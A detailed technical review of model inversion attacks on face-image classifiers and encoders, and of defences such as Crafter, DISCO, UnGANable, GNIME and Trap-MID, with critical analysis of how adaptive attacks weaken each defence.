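Nobody can compute the inner minimum exactly for a deep decoder. Training the defender and adversary in turns gives a rough approximation, but *Adversarial Representation Learning With Closed-Form Solvers* (Sadeghi, Wang and Boddeti, 2020) describes this as often unstable in practice. The paper instead models the adversary as a kernel ridge regression, whose best fit has an exact formula. The defender then always faces the best adversary of that type, though a deep network might still be stronger. *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation* (Zhao, Chi and colleagues, 2020) noted how little theory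 supported these methods and analysed what they can guarantee against a worst-case adversary.

### Three defences that train against an opponent

Xiao, Tsai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Learning of Privacy-Preserving and Task-Oriented Representations*, train the encoder against a black-box decoder. The decoder learns to reconstruct the image, while the encoder learns to do the server's task and to make the reconstruction worse. They want features that no decoder can invert, but note that trying every possible decoder isn't feasible.

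They then attacked the finished encoder with a separate decoder. The cosine similarity between its reconstructions and the original faces was 0.515, compared with 0.551 for an ordinary encoder. When they strengthened the attacker's training with a GAN loss, the figures were 0.513 and 0.585. The server's average correlation score on 40 facial attributes, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.641 to 0.612.

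Similarity fell much further, from 0.98 to 0.36, when the features came from the network's first layers. The server's score there was 0.65, about the same as without the defence. The rest of the network could therefore still predict all 40 attributes from features that the decoder could hardly invert. This looks a little like the switch to s = −1, in that much of the information is still present in a form that the decoder hasn't learned to use.

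Xiao and colleagues acknowledge the problem. If Z stands for the features, then

H(X | Dec(Z)) ≥ H(X | Z)

where H is the uncertainty that remains about the image X. A decoder can only lose information, so someone who sees its output is at least as uncertain as someone who sees the features. Training aims to raise the left-hand side, but protection against every attack requires a high value on the right. They also use squared error in place of the left-hand side, which is a further gap. In the example with s = −1 and d = 1, the squared error is 4, yet the decoder's output is always −x and so reveals x completely.

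*DISCO* (Singh, Chopra et al., 2020) hides parts of the features instead of retraining the encoder to hide information. The features consist of many channels, each a small grid of numbers. For every image, a pruning network chooses which channels to switch off, and it learns to do this by training against a proxy decoder that tries to reconstruct the image. The encoder's weights are trained only for the server's task. Because channels often repeat one another, DISCO first splits the image into 64 patches so that different channels hold different parts of it.

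In one test, the attacker adjusted an untrained network until the picture it produced had the intercepted features. The reconstructions had an SSIM of 0.88 without a defence, 0.68 with an earlier adversarial method and 0.38 with DISCO. Task accuracy was 95.7% with DISCO and 97.4% without a defence. A decoder trained on protected features was a stronger attack on DISCO, although Singh and colleagues report that its pictures did not preserve the person's identity. They warn that judging a defence by its proxy adversary alone "may give a false sense of privacy".

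**TIPRDC** (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2020) is for a company that collects features before it knows what it will train on them. It trains the encoder against a classifier that predicts a private attribute, such as gender. Because the task is unknown, it also trains the encoder to maximise the mutual information between the image and the features taken together with the private attribute. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another, so this second goal keeps as much as possible of everything except the attribute.

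TIPRDC did well when its designers retrained the attacker. On CelebA, a new classifier with the default architecture guessed gender correctly 59.0% of the time, and three other classifiers scored between 59.8% and 61.1%. One of the three has the same listed layers as the default, so the test covers only three architectures. Changing the architecture gained the attacker at most about 2 percentage points.

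Researchers are still developing this family. *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (2025) tries to confuse the adversary mainly between similar classes, to prevent trivial solutions.

### What continued training did

Wang and colleagues further trained the attacker against each defence, using protected features from public images. They started with the decoder from the basic attack, which had been trained for 500 epochs (passes through the data), and trained it for 70 more.

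Against DISCO on LFW, attack accuracy rose from 0% to 47%, 60% or 63%, depending on how strongly DISCO favoured privacy. Attack accuracy against adversarial learning started much lower than against Crafter and ended much higher. Against TIPRDC on CelebA, it rose by more than 15%, though it's unclear whether this means percentage points. Against Crafter, the retrained decoder did no better than the original and sometimes worse.

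DISCO still offered some protection after this. The same kind of decoder identified 93% of people from unprotected LFW features, so DISCO reduced attack accuracy by a third to a half. The initial 0% was a poor measure of its strength, because an attacker who can query the defence would train on its output from the start.

TIPRDC's failure has more to do with identity than with retraining. Identity depends on most of what a face looks like, unlike gender, which is one narrow attribute. Wang and colleagues argue that an encoder can't remove identity and also keep as much of the image as possible. They describe the method inconsistently, writing in one passage that TIPRDC minimises the mutual information between features and image. This is probably a slip, because an encoder that discarded this information would be unlikely to leave attack accuracy above 40%, as TIPRDC's did.

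### Does retraining against Crafter have to fail?

Wang and colleagues argue that Crafter should withstand an attacker who retrains against it. Older defences push the result away from the original image, and a retrained attacker can learn to reverse that push. Against Crafter, the attacker must instead learn to turn a stranger's face into the user's, which is impossible if the two faces are independent. Training on such pairs would only make the attacker's model worse, so they conclude that the simulated attacker is already stronger than any retrained version.

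The argument holds only if each reconstruction is independent of the user. Crafter's privacy loss doesn't ensure this, because it compares groups of faces. Suppose faces are single numbers, two users have faces 1 and 5, and two strangers have faces 2 and 6. The smallest change that makes the groups match is to move 1 to 2 and 5 to 6. The earth mover's distance between the groups is then zero, but an attacker who learns to subtract 1 recovers both users' faces.

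Crafter's utility loss favours such pairings because it penalises large changes to the features, so a user will tend to be paired with a stranger whose features are already fairly close. The link should be weaker for real faces, which differ in many more ways than one number can. Crafter also draws new strangers on each run.

The test results also suggest that the reconstructions depend on the users. CelebA has about 20 photographs per person, so the private set of 21,000 images contains roughly 1,000 people. A reconstruction with no connection to the user would match the right person about 0.1% of the time. At β = 1, the basic WGAN attack matched the right person 8.59% of the time.

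Another premise is that the attacker sees only the reconstructed stranger. This holds for the white-box attack in the retraining test, which first finds the latent code z* for the protected features and then adjusts the generator G to reduce ‖G(z*) − X‖. But a decoder takes the features directly as input, including the part that the defender's generator can't produce.

In the earlier linear example, the user's features were (3, 1) = (1, 2) + (2, −1), and Crafter replaced them with (5, 5) = (3, 6) + (2, −1). A retrained decoder could learn to compute (2F₁ − F₂)/5, where F₁ and F₂ are the two features. The result is 1 before and after the defence, whichever stranger Crafter uses, so the decoder can still recover how much of (2, −1) the user's features contain.

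The service also needs the features to stay informative. If the server can still recognise hair colour and other visible traits from them, an attacker who retrains a decoder should be able to recover something of the user's appearance, though perhaps not enough to identify anyone.

Training on Crafter's output can't leave the attacker worse off, because the attacker can keep the old weights and use whichever version works better. The experiments support only the narrower claim that 70 more epochs of training didn't help one kind of decoder.

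An attacker could also train a network to turn protected features back into the original ones, then run the usual search on its output. The attacker could make all the training pairs from public photographs. None of Wang and colleagues' adaptive attacks does this.

### Averaging repeated queries

Crafter draws random faces each time it runs, so the same photograph gets different protected features on different occasions. An attacker who intercepts several versions can average them. If the change on query i is δᵢ, the average of n queries is

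Enc(X) + (δ₁ + … + δₙ)/n

If the changes are independent and have a mean of zero, averaging over n queries reduces their typical size to 1/√n of the original, so five queries would leave about 45%. Averaging doesn't remove any change that is the same on every query.

Wang and colleagues tested this on CelebA by protecting the same batch of 64 images five times. At β = 1, averaging raised attack accuracy from 8.59% to 20.31%. Attack accuracy without a defence was 49.22%, so averaging over five queries reversed 29% of the reduction that Crafter had achieved.

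| Attack on CelebA | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic WGAN attack | 5.98% | 8.59% | 13.02% |
| Averaging five queries | 10.16% | 20.31% | 26.56% |
| Averaging when Crafter shuffles the batch | 0% | 0% | 0.52% |

The proposed remedy is to shuffle the images within the batch before each run. An attacker who averages by position then mixes the features of different people, and attack accuracy drops almost to zero.

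This works only if the attacker can't undo the shuffling. Suppose two images have features 0 and 10. Crafter sends (1, 9) on the first query and, after shuffling, (11, −1) on the second. Averaging by position gives (6, 4), which is useless. But the attacker can see that 1 probably belongs with −1 and 9 with 11, and averaging these pairs gives exactly 0 and 10.

Crafter keeps its changes small to preserve utility, so protected versions of one image may well be closer to each other than to protected versions of other images. A dishonest server could also match versions by comparing its own predictions, since two versions of the same face should get similar attributes. Wang and colleagues don't report a test in which the attacker matches the features before averaging, though it would be fairly easy to run.

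For batches of only a few images, Crafter instead saves the protected features and sends the same ones again. Reusing them gives the attacker nothing to average, so it seems safer than shuffling for large batches too. Storage shouldn't be a serious obstacle, since each image's features in the CelebA test contain 16,384 numbers, or about 64 kilobytes at standard precision. Saved features wouldn't help when a user sends several slightly different photographs, such as consecutive video frames.

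### When the attacker has leaked data

Wang and colleagues tested attacks that use leaked data. Retraining the WGAN with 10% of each person's private images raised attack accuracy at β = 1 only to 10.93%, while the classifier trained on named, unprotected features identified 17.97% of people. The second figure probably understates how much the protected features reveal about identity, because the classifier was not trained on any. An attacker with named photographs could run Crafter on them first and train the classifier on the protected features it produces.

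An attacker may not need names. Xiao and colleagues describe an attack that trains a network to predict, from an encoder's features, the features a face-recognition system would compute from the original photograph. The attack never produces an image and can be trained on public faces alone. Against their own defence, the predicted and true recognition features had a similarity of 0.574, compared with 0.835 for an ordinary encoder.

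An attacker could train the same kind of network on Crafter's output for public faces, apply it to an unknown user, and search a database of named photographs for the closest match. This attack fits Wang and colleagues' usual assumptions about the attacker, and they mention the risk that an attacker will link a reconstruction to an external database, but they don't test the attack.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that passing their tests doesn't make Crafter "bullet-proof" and that more advanced attacks may break it. DRAG, a more advanced attack, has already got past DISCO, at least at its weaker settings.

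## Other defences built against a simulated attacker

Researchers have also simulated attackers to protect photographs posted online, a classifier's explanations of its decisions, and its confidence scores. These defences rely on different assumptions about the attacker, so they give some evidence about which wrong assumptions weaken a defence most.

### UnGANable: photographs that resist editing

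Li, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *UnGANable*, consider an attacker who already has someone's photograph and wants to edit it, for example to add glasses or change the person's age. The attacker first looks for a latent code that makes a GAN reproduce the photograph, then edits the code. This first step, GAN inversion, is nearly the same search as feature inversion:

z* = argmin over z of L_rec(x, G(z))

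Here x is the photograph, and L_rec is the squared pixel error plus a perceptual loss, which compares features from a ready-made image network. UnGANable tries to make the search end at a different person's face, so that the edited picture no longer shows the victim. It doesn't hide anyone's appearance, since the attacker can already see the face.

Before posting the photograph, the user replaces it with a "cloaked" version x̂. On a scale from 0 to 1, no pixel value may change by more than a budget ε. Within that limit, the defence maximises

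κ · d(E(x̂), z_x) + (1 − κ) · d(F(x̂), F(x))

The first term moves the latent code away from z_x, the code that inversion finds for the original photograph. The second changes the features that F, a publicly available ResNet-18, extracts from the picture. The function d measures how different two vectors are, and κ sets the balance between the terms. E is a network that estimates an image's latent code. It is an encoder in the paper's terminology, but it does a different job from the encoders in split inference.

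The defence needs E to calculate how each small change to the photograph would change the attacker's result. Crafter gets this derivative from the implicit function theorem. UnGANable instead trains a "shadow encoder", a second ResNet-18, to imitate the search. It generates images from random codes and trains the encoder to recover those codes. This provides unlimited training examples with known codes, and the trained network is easy to differentiate. But the shadow encoder learns only from clean generated images, so its estimate for a cloaked photograph may differ from the code a real search would find.

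### From full access to none

The paper tests two attacks. The optimisation attack starts from a random code and takes 500 steps. The hybrid attack uses the attacker's own encoder to guess a good starting code, then takes 100 steps. The defence has five versions, all of which use the public feature extractor.

| Version | Attack | What else the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Cloak v0 | Optimisation | The attacker's generator and inversion method |
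| Cloak v1 | Optimisation | Nothing |
| Cloak v2 | Hybrid | The attacker's encoder |
| Cloak v3 | Hybrid | Many queries to the attacker's encoder |
| Cloak v4 | Hybrid | Nothing |

The defender might have full access to the attacker's GAN. The paper assumes that attackers can download their GANs from sites such as GitHub, so the defender could download the same one.

Against the hybrid attack, Li and colleagues push the encoder's guess towards zero rather than just away from the right code. In a preliminary test, searches that started from a code of all zeros made almost no progress. Cloak v2 uses the attacker's encoder for this, while Cloak v3 has to train a copy. A small generator makes images for which the copy and the original give different outputs, and the copy is trained to match the original's outputs on them.

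The main tests used four GANs: DCGAN (an early convolutional GAN), a WGAN and two versions of StyleGAN. For each, the researchers took 500 generated faces that the attacker could normally reconstruct. They measured the matching rate, the share of reconstructions that a face-verification network still accepts as the same person.

Cloak v0, which had full access to StyleGAN2, gave better protection at every budget than Cloak v1, which had less access. With Cloak v0, the matching rate fell from 86% at ε = 0.01 to 15.6% at ε = 0.1. At the largest budget, Cloak v0 also damaged the photograph less, with an SSIM of 0.83 compared with 0.78 for Cloak v1. Some of these larger changes are visible to the naked eye.

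Part of Cloak v0's advantage may come from tuning. Li and colleagues searched for the best κ separately at each budget, and Cloak v0 with κ = 0 is identical to Cloak v1. If they chose κ by the matching rate on the test images, Cloak v0 could hardly have done worse than Cloak v1.

Copying the attacker's encoder helped much less than having the real one. Cloak v2 clearly outperformed both Cloak v3 and Cloak v4, and the gap widened as the budget grew. The chosen values of κ are consistent with this result. With the real encoder, the best setting for both StyleGANs put all the weight on the latent code at nine of the ten budgets. The best setting for the first StyleGAN with the copied encoder gave the latent code no weight at three budgets, so the copy contributed nothing at those budgets.

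DCGAN and the WGAN were easier to disrupt than the StyleGANs, so the researchers capped ε at 0.07 for them instead of 0.1. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, since DCGAN and the WGAN produce CelebA faces at 64 by 64 and 128 by 128 pixels, while the StyleGANs produce FFHQ faces at 256 by 256.

Cloaks v1 and v4 lowered the matching rate for all four GANs, even though neither cloak uses a generator. The paper includes no test of a cloak built with one GAN against an attacker who uses another, which is the most important test for a defender with a substitute generator.

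### Why a small change can work

Real photographs were easier to protect than generated faces. These are the matching rates for StyleGAN2 at ε = 0.05:

| Attack | Generated faces | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation (Cloak v1) | 47.4% | 7.2% |
| Hybrid (Cloak v4) | 60.6% | 19.1% |

The 200 real photographs were the FFHQ images that StyleGAN2 inverted best. Li and colleagues explain the difference by noting that every generated face has an exact latent code, while a real photograph may not.

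The defence relies heavily on the attacker's search going wrong, as a linear generator shows. The generator from the earlier example turns a code z into (z, 2z), so the photograph (1, 2) has code 1. If the cloak adds 0.1 to both numbers, the attacker's best-fitting code is (1.1 + 2 · 2.1)/5 = 1.06, and the reconstruction is (1.06, 2.12). With any linear generator and squared error, the reconstruction changes by no more than the photograph did, so a cloak too small to notice could never turn one person into another.

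Even with a real GAN, the original code of a generated face still fits the cloaked picture almost perfectly, with a mean squared pixel error of at most 0.0025 at ε = 0.05. The cloak can therefore work either by stopping the search from finding this code or by misleading the perceptual loss so that the attacker prefers another one. An attacker could respond with a better search or a different loss.

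The paper's adaptive tests partly support this. More steps raised the matching rate. For the optimisation attack, it rose steeply up to 1,000 steps and slowly from there to 5,000. The main tests stopped at 500 steps, so their attack was weaker than it could have been. Slightly smoothing the cloaked picture also helped the attacker a little, while adding noise made the attack less effective. None of the four adaptive tests changed the loss.

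In the fourth test, the attacker retrained the encoder on between 5,000 and 35,000 cloaked photographs, and the matching rate fell slightly. This is unsurprising, because the training taught the encoder to reproduce the cloaked pictures. Li and colleagues recognise that the attacker should train on pairs of cloaked and clean pictures, but dismiss this as unrealistic because someone who has the clean picture has no need to remove the cloak. That is true of the victim's photograph, but the attacker could make training pairs from other people's photographs by running UnGANable, whose code is public.

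All of UnGANable's tests search over StyleGAN's first latent code, z. The paper acknowledges that searching over the later code, w, gives better inversions, but leaves this to future work. A defender could therefore have the right generator and still face an attack that the defence hasn't been tested against. UnGANable also offers no protection against editing tools such as StarGAN v2, which turn one picture into another without looking for a latent code.

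Li and colleagues also compared UnGANable with Fawkes, a defence against face recognition that moves a photograph's features towards another person's. UnGANable moves them away from the original in any direction. UnGANable did much better against the optimisation attack and about the same or slightly worse against the hybrid one. This seems to be evidence against Crafter's strategy of pulling towards a stranger, but UnGANable and Fawkes also use different feature extractors, and the attacker could not learn to reverse the change in either test.

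### GNIME: noise for explanations

Some services return an explanation with each prediction, usually a map of how much each pixel influenced the decision. The map can reveal a lot about the picture. *Learning to Generate Inversion-Resistant Model Explanations* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2022) proposes a defence called GNIME. It assumes an attacker who intercepts the prediction and the map for a private photograph and uses a trained network to reconstruct the photograph from both.

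GNIME trains a noise generator against a simulated inversion network. Let e be the original map, ê the altered one, ŷ the prediction and INV the inversion network. Jeong and colleagues alternate between two steps:

1. Train INV to minimise R(x, INV(e, ŷ)) + R(x, INV(ê, ŷ)).
2. Train the noise generator to minimise D(e, ê) − λ · R(x, INV(ê, ŷ)).

R is the squared error of the reconstruction and D is the squared change to the map. The first step includes the original maps so that the simulated attacker doesn't specialise too narrowly in altered ones. After 500 rounds, the defender discards INV and keeps only the noise generator. The method requires the target's training data, which a company protecting its own model would have.

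In the tests, the attacker trains a new network on the protected maps, the kind of retraining that undid most of DISCO's protection. The table gives attack accuracy on a CelebA classifier of 1,000 people for three ways of computing the map (Grad, Grad-CAM and LRP). The last column is for an attacker who uses only the prediction.

| Map | Attacker's training faces | No defence | GNIME | Prediction only |
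|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad | CelebA | 10.0% | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| Grad-CAM | CelebA | 11.0% | 4.5% | 2.2% |
| LRP | CelebA | 21.5% | 3.3% | 2.2% |
| Grad | FaceScrub | 9.7% | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| Grad-CAM | FaceScrub | 10.1% | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| LRP | FaceScrub | 20.9% | 0.1% | 1.7% |

When the attacker trained on CelebA, GNIME removed most of what the explanation maps added to the attack. Protection seemed to improve when the attacker trained on FaceScrub instead, with the reduction for LRP maps rising from 85% to 99%.

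The second figure is too generous. An accuracy of 0.1% is what random guessing would achieve with 1,000 people, and the attacker could reach 1.7% by ignoring the map. Taking 1.7% as the attacker's best result gives a reduction of 92%. Protection still improved, and a weaker attack doesn't explain the improvement, because changing the training data hardly affected the results without the defence.

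The main alternative to GNIME in these tests was noise computed separately for each map, using gradients from a simulated inversion network. With LRP maps, attack accuracy was 12.1% with this noise, 15.6% with random noise of about the same size and 3.3% with GNIME. Jeong and colleagues conclude that the computed noise fails to generalise to an independently trained inversion network. But the attacker had also trained on maps containing this noise and may have learned to compensate for it. A test against an independent network trained only on clean maps would distinguish between these explanations.

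These comparisons change the attacker's weights and training data but not its network design. Most of the protection against LRP also degraded the explanations somewhat. Jeong and colleagues multiplied each photograph by its original map and, separately, by its altered map. The two results had a feature similarity of 0.67 for LRP on CelebA and 0.81 for Grad.

### Adversarial noise for confidence scores

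A classifier's confidence scores can be enough to reconstruct its input, even without an explanation. Wen, Yiu and Hui proposed adding noise to the scores in *Defending Against Model Inversion Attack by Adversarial Examples* (2021). The defender trains an inversion network A on the same kind of public images as the attacker uses, then looks for the noise that most increases A's reconstruction error. The defender doesn't need to retrain the classifier or access its private training data.

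The defender adds the noise n to the raw scores c, before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. The result is then always a valid set of probabilities. Each of ten steps moves every raw score by a fixed amount in the direction that increases the error. A correction then raises the predicted class's score if another class has overtaken it:

m = max(0, max(c + n) − (c + n)_l)

where l is the predicted class. Strictly, this only brings the two scores level. If the raw scores are (3, 1) and the noise is (−3, 1), the result is (0, 2), and the correction gives (2, 2). A small extra margin would prevent ties, though the classifier's accuracy didn't change in the paper's tests.

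Wen and colleagues tested an attacker with a different architecture by removing two hidden layers from the defender's inversion network but not from the attacker's. On FaceScrub, the attacker's mean squared error rose from 0.0126 without the defence to 0.2453 with it, a factor of almost 20. On handwritten digits, it rose from 0.0096 to 0.0663. Noise made with one network therefore clearly raised the error of a somewhat different one. The paper doesn't report the error when both networks have the same layers, so it is unknown how much the mismatch weakened the defence.

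The FaceScrub error of 0.2453 is suspiciously large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, guessing a plain mid-grey picture gives an error of at most 0.25, and usually much less for a photograph, so the attacker would probably do better to ignore the scores and guess grey. A very large error can mean that the attacker is misreading information that the scores still contain, as in the earlier example of the encoder that switched from s = 1 to s = −1.

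The adaptive test supports this reading. When the attacker trained the inversion network to withstand such noise, the error fell from 0.2453 to 0.0271. That is still about twice the undefended error, but retraining reversed 94% of the increase the defence had caused. Wen and colleagues write that performance "drops a little" and that the defence is still effective, which seems too optimistic.

The paper also proposes two improvements to the defence. Giving the defender's own inversion network the same kind of robust training raised the error to 0.1657, and using larger steps raised it to 0.0562. The first is promising because it disturbed the scores less than the second did. However, the paper doesn't report whether the attacker retrained against these improved versions, and retraining defeated the original defence.

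### Interfering with training

In late 2024, researchers began to use data poisoning against inversion models. An attacker who trains such a model on a service's outputs has to collect them first, and the provider can alter them so that the model learns to reconstruct images badly. Retraining, which normally helps the attacker, could then make the attack worse. But the provider has to predict how a model will learn from the altered data, so a wrong guess about the attacker's architecture or training method could still weaken the defence.

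*NetGuard* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) changes how the protected classifier is trained. It uses a GAN to construct fake training samples that mislead class inversion. To preserve the classifier's usefulness, it also uses continual learning (methods for teaching a network new material without losing what it already knows). The journal version, *A GAN-Based Defense Framework Against Model Inversion Attacks* (2023), adds a loss that attaches misleading features to the protected person's label.

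If the defender has trained the classifier to label certain fake faces as, say, Alice, an attacker searching for Alice's face may find one of those instead. This is similar to Crafter's use of strangers' faces, except that the defender changes the classifier once instead of changing every set of features.

The fakes can only divert attackers whose generators can produce something like them. If the defender's GAN makes fakes that a particular StyleGAN can't approximate, a search with that StyleGAN may miss them and continue towards Alice. Fakes could also make an access-control system less secure, since a stranger who looks like one of them might pass as Alice.

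NetGuard's tests cover very different attacks, including KEDMI, by Chen and colleagues, and the StyleGAN attack MIRROR. The journal version adds a black-box attack that uses a trained inversion network. Gong and colleagues report that NetGuard outperformed two earlier defences against these attacks on three face datasets. This result alone doesn't show that protection transfers evenly across generators, because a defence can outperform others in every test and still protect much better against one generator than another.

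### Architecture, data or access?

| Defence | What the defender simulates | What the defender alters | Was the attacker's architecture different? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnGANable, Cloak v0 | The search with the attacker's own GAN | Photographs | No |
| UnGANable, Cloaks v1 and v4 | No attacker, only a public feature extractor | Photographs | Four GANs, none used in the defence |
| GNIME | An inversion network | Explanations | Not varied in the main comparisons |
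| Wen and colleagues | An inversion network | Confidence scores | Yes, with two extra hidden layers |
| NetGuard | Fake samples from a GAN | The classifier's training | Attacks with several kinds of generator |

Protection fell most clearly when the defender lost access to the attacker's models. UnGANable did worse with a copy of the attacker's encoder than with the original, and also worse when it had no generator. But the copied encoder introduces other errors, because it has different weights from the original, may have a different architecture, and was trained on artificial images. Access may matter mainly because the defender then doesn't have to guess all these things.

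In GNIME's tests, the defence was no weaker when the defender and attacker trained on different datasets, but the two datasets, CelebA and FaceScrub, both contain celebrity faces. A defender who trained on adult celebrities might do worse against an attacker who trained on children's faces, if the private photographs also showed children.

The evidence on architecture is the weakest. Wen and colleagues changed only two layers and didn't report the matched case. In their adaptive test, better training alone recovered nearly all of the attacker's lost accuracy, so a defender who focuses on architecture could easily overlook the bigger threat from better training.

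UnGANable's two StyleGANs would suit a more direct test of architecture because they have the same latent dimension, training faces and resolution. A researcher could build Cloak v0 with one and attack it with the other, then swap them. Retraining each StyleGAN from a new random start would show how much of any loss of protection comes from the weights alone.

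## Defences that simulate no generator

A defender who can't guess the attacker's generator could try to resist class inversion by changing how the classifier learns, without simulating an attack. Several defences of this kind have excellent published results. In 2026, however, researchers sharply raised attack accuracy against most of them without changing the generator, so these defences seem to rely on other guesses about the attacker.

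### Changing how the classifier learns

Four of the defences aim to leave less private information in the classifier. MID (2020) penalises an estimate of the mutual information between the training images and the classifier's internal features. BiDO (2022) adds two terms to the ordinary training loss L(θ), which Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Defending against Model Inversion Attacks via Random Erasing*, write as

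L(θ) + λ₁ · Σⱼ d(x, zⱼ) − λ₂ · Σⱼ d(zⱼ, y)

Here x is the image, zⱼ the features at layer j, y the correct label and d a measure of statistical dependence. The first term makes the features depend less on the image, and the second makes them depend more on the label, which helps preserve accuracy. TL-DMI (2024) starts with a network trained on public images and fine-tunes only its later layers on the private photographs.

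Tran and colleagues' defence, MIDRE, covers a random square of every training image, at least 10% of its area, with a plain colour. Against a CelebA classifier, MIDRE lowered KEDMI's attack accuracy from 78.5% to 34.7%, but PLG-MI's only from 97.5% to 66.6%. The classifier's accuracy on real photographs fell from 86.9% to 79.9%. Tran and colleagues argue that the classifier learns less because it is shown less of each face. But the square moves each time a photograph is used in training, so over many passes the classifier is probably shown nearly all of the face.

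Other defences interfere with the attacker's search. Ordinary training sets a target probability of 1 for the right person and 0 for everyone else. Negative label smoothing sets the targets slightly above 1 and slightly below 0. No probability can reach these targets, so training keeps pushing the scores apart and the classifier becomes overconfident. LoFT, first released as CALoR, compresses the features into a few dimensions before the final layer. According to the survey *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (2024), LoFT then applies a function that flattens at large values, which weakens the gradient the attacker needs.

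The most elaborate is Trap-MID, by Liu and Chen (2024), in *Trap-MID*. The defender gives each person y a trigger, a faint pattern k_y, and blends it into photographs of other people:

X′ = (1 − b)X + b · k_y

Trap-MID trains the classifier to label any photograph containing the trigger for identity y as y, whoever the photograph shows. An attacker trying to reconstruct y's face should then find the trigger instead. To keep the triggers inconspicuous, the defender trains a discriminator to detect them and adjusts them to fool it. On CelebA, Trap-MID lowered the accuracy of the PLG-MI attack from 95.8% to 6.2%. A test based on the classifier's features detected triggers in 79% of the reconstructions.

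### Which assumptions remain?

Trap-MID still assumes that the attacker's generator can produce the trigger. Liu and Chen prove that triggered images become likelier answers to the attack than private ones when δ is greater than ε. Here δ measures how much more strongly the classifier responds to the trigger than to the real face, and ε measures how unnatural the triggered images are. But they judge naturalness against real images, not the generator's output. If the generator can't produce the trigger, the attack can't reach the trap, and NetGuard's fakes have the same limitation.

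Smith and colleagues tested Trap-MID on FaceScrub with b = 0.007, which changes each pixel by less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. It's unclear how well a StyleGAN can reproduce such a faint pattern.

Trap-MID also does worse if the attacker uses other classifiers alongside the target. LOMMA's extra classifiers aren't trained on the target's behaviour on triggered images, so they may not learn the trap. With LOMMA, GMI still reached 41.6% against Trap-MID, compared with 67.6% against an undefended classifier.

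Liu and Chen also tested an attacker who knows what the triggers look like to the classifier and steers away from them. The average feature-space distance from a reconstruction to the nearest private photograph fell from 2,056 to 1,400, compared with 1,174 for the undefended classifier. The result varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 382.

Negative label smoothing and LoFT depend instead on a guess about the attacker's loss and step size. Both make the gradient less useful, so they may fail if the attacker chooses a loss or step size that works better with such gradients. MID, BiDO, TL-DMI and MIDRE make no obvious assumption about the attack, but part of their protection could still come from the attacker's search stopping too early.

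### Changing only the loss and the step size

Smith and colleagues tested this with the new losses and tenfold step size that had strengthened PPA against undefended classifiers, and again kept PPA's StyleGAN fixed. They attacked nine defences, as well as Mixup and two strengths of adversarial training, with two architectures and two sets of faces.

The more successful of their two losses borrows the idea behind negative label smoothing. For C people and a target person c, it is

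L = −Σⱼ qⱼ log pⱼ

where pⱼ is the probability the classifier gives to person j. The weights are q_c = 1 − s + s/C for the target and s/C for everyone else. The gradient with respect to the target's raw score is p_c − q_c. With ordinary cross-entropy, s = 0 and q_c = 1, so the gradient vanishes as the classifier becomes certain. With s = −0.05 and FaceScrub's 530 people, q_c is about 1.05. The gradient is then still about −0.05 when p_c reaches 1, so the search can continue.

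These are the results for ResNet-152 classifiers of FaceScrub. "Strongest" is the highest attack accuracy among the standard attack and the two adapted versions.

| Classifier | Accuracy on real photographs | PPA, standard | PPA, strongest | IF-GMI, standard | IF-GMI, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 94.3% | 82.3% | 96.9% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| MID | 95.0% | 39.1% | 59.0% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
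| BiDO | 92.0% | 75.4% | 87.6% | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| TL-DMI | 89.1% | 15.1% | 45.9% | 38.3% | 38.3% |
| MIDRE | 94.1% | 45.6% | 70.4% | 77.4% | 77.4% |
| Trap-MID | 92.6% | 40.1% | 87.3% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| Negative label smoothing | 91.1% | 10.5% | 69.2% | 8.7% | 53.2% |
| Mixup | 97.1% | 48.8% | 90.6% | 76.1% | 76.1% |

PPA's attack accuracy rose by a factor of 1.16 (BiDO) to 6.59 (negative label smoothing). This range excludes one experimental model, AT-AT, against which the adapted attacks did no better than the standard one.

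The changes also reversed the ranking. Negative label smoothing looked like the best defence under standard PPA, but TL-DMI is the best when the attacker picks the strongest attack, followed by MID. TL-DMI still halves the attacker's success, although it has the lowest accuracy on real photographs. The attack score of 87.3% against Trap-MID is higher than standard PPA's score against the undefended classifier.

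On CelebA, attack accuracy against negative label smoothing barely rose, from 34.0% to 35.9%. Against MID it rose from 47.4% to 78.1%, above the 69.5% for an undefended classifier under the strongest attack. In that test, MID seems to have made the private faces easier to recover.

The loss and the step size changed together, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects. With plain cross-entropy and the larger steps, PPA reached 46.7% against negative label smoothing on FaceScrub. The modified loss added the remaining 22.5 points. Smith and colleagues point out that the designers of negative label smoothing had tried cross-entropy and a larger step size against it only separately, so they missed the weakness.

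The same changes were much less useful for IF-GMI, which also searches between the generator's layers. They greatly improved the attack on negative label smoothing and slightly improved it on two defences that alter the network's skip connections, but otherwise they made no difference or weakened it. Against the undefended classifier, for example, the attack's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 90.8% with one loss and 78.1% with the other. The tenfold increase in step size may be too large for IF-GMI. Defenders therefore need to tune each attack against each defence rather than rely on one "adaptive" setting for every attack.

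### A second evaluation model

Smith and colleagues scored the same reconstructions with a second evaluation model, trained on adversarial examples, which should therefore depend more on visible features. For one adversarially trained target, attack accuracy rose from 43.0% with the usual evaluator to 90.1% with the second, but for the undefended classifier it fell from 82.3% to 46.3%.

They conclude that the usual evaluator underestimates leakage from models that rely on visible features. This is plausible, but the second evaluator was trained much like those models and might share their mistakes, a problem Ho and colleagues found with ordinary evaluators. A test with human participants would help show which score is more accurate.

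The main result doesn't depend on the choice of evaluator. With the second evaluator, the strongest attack still raised accuracy from 6.9% to 47.6% against negative label smoothing and from 23.2% to 65.5% against Trap-MID.

### False certainty

False certainty may explain why a larger step or a different loss helps so much. In *Confidently Wrong*, Zhang and colleagues use the term for classifiers that are confident about faces of people they were never trained on, when a good classifier should be unsure. Average confidence in the best guess for such faces was 0.42 without a defence, 0.60 with BiDO, 0.88 with MIDRE and 0.90 with negative label smoothing.

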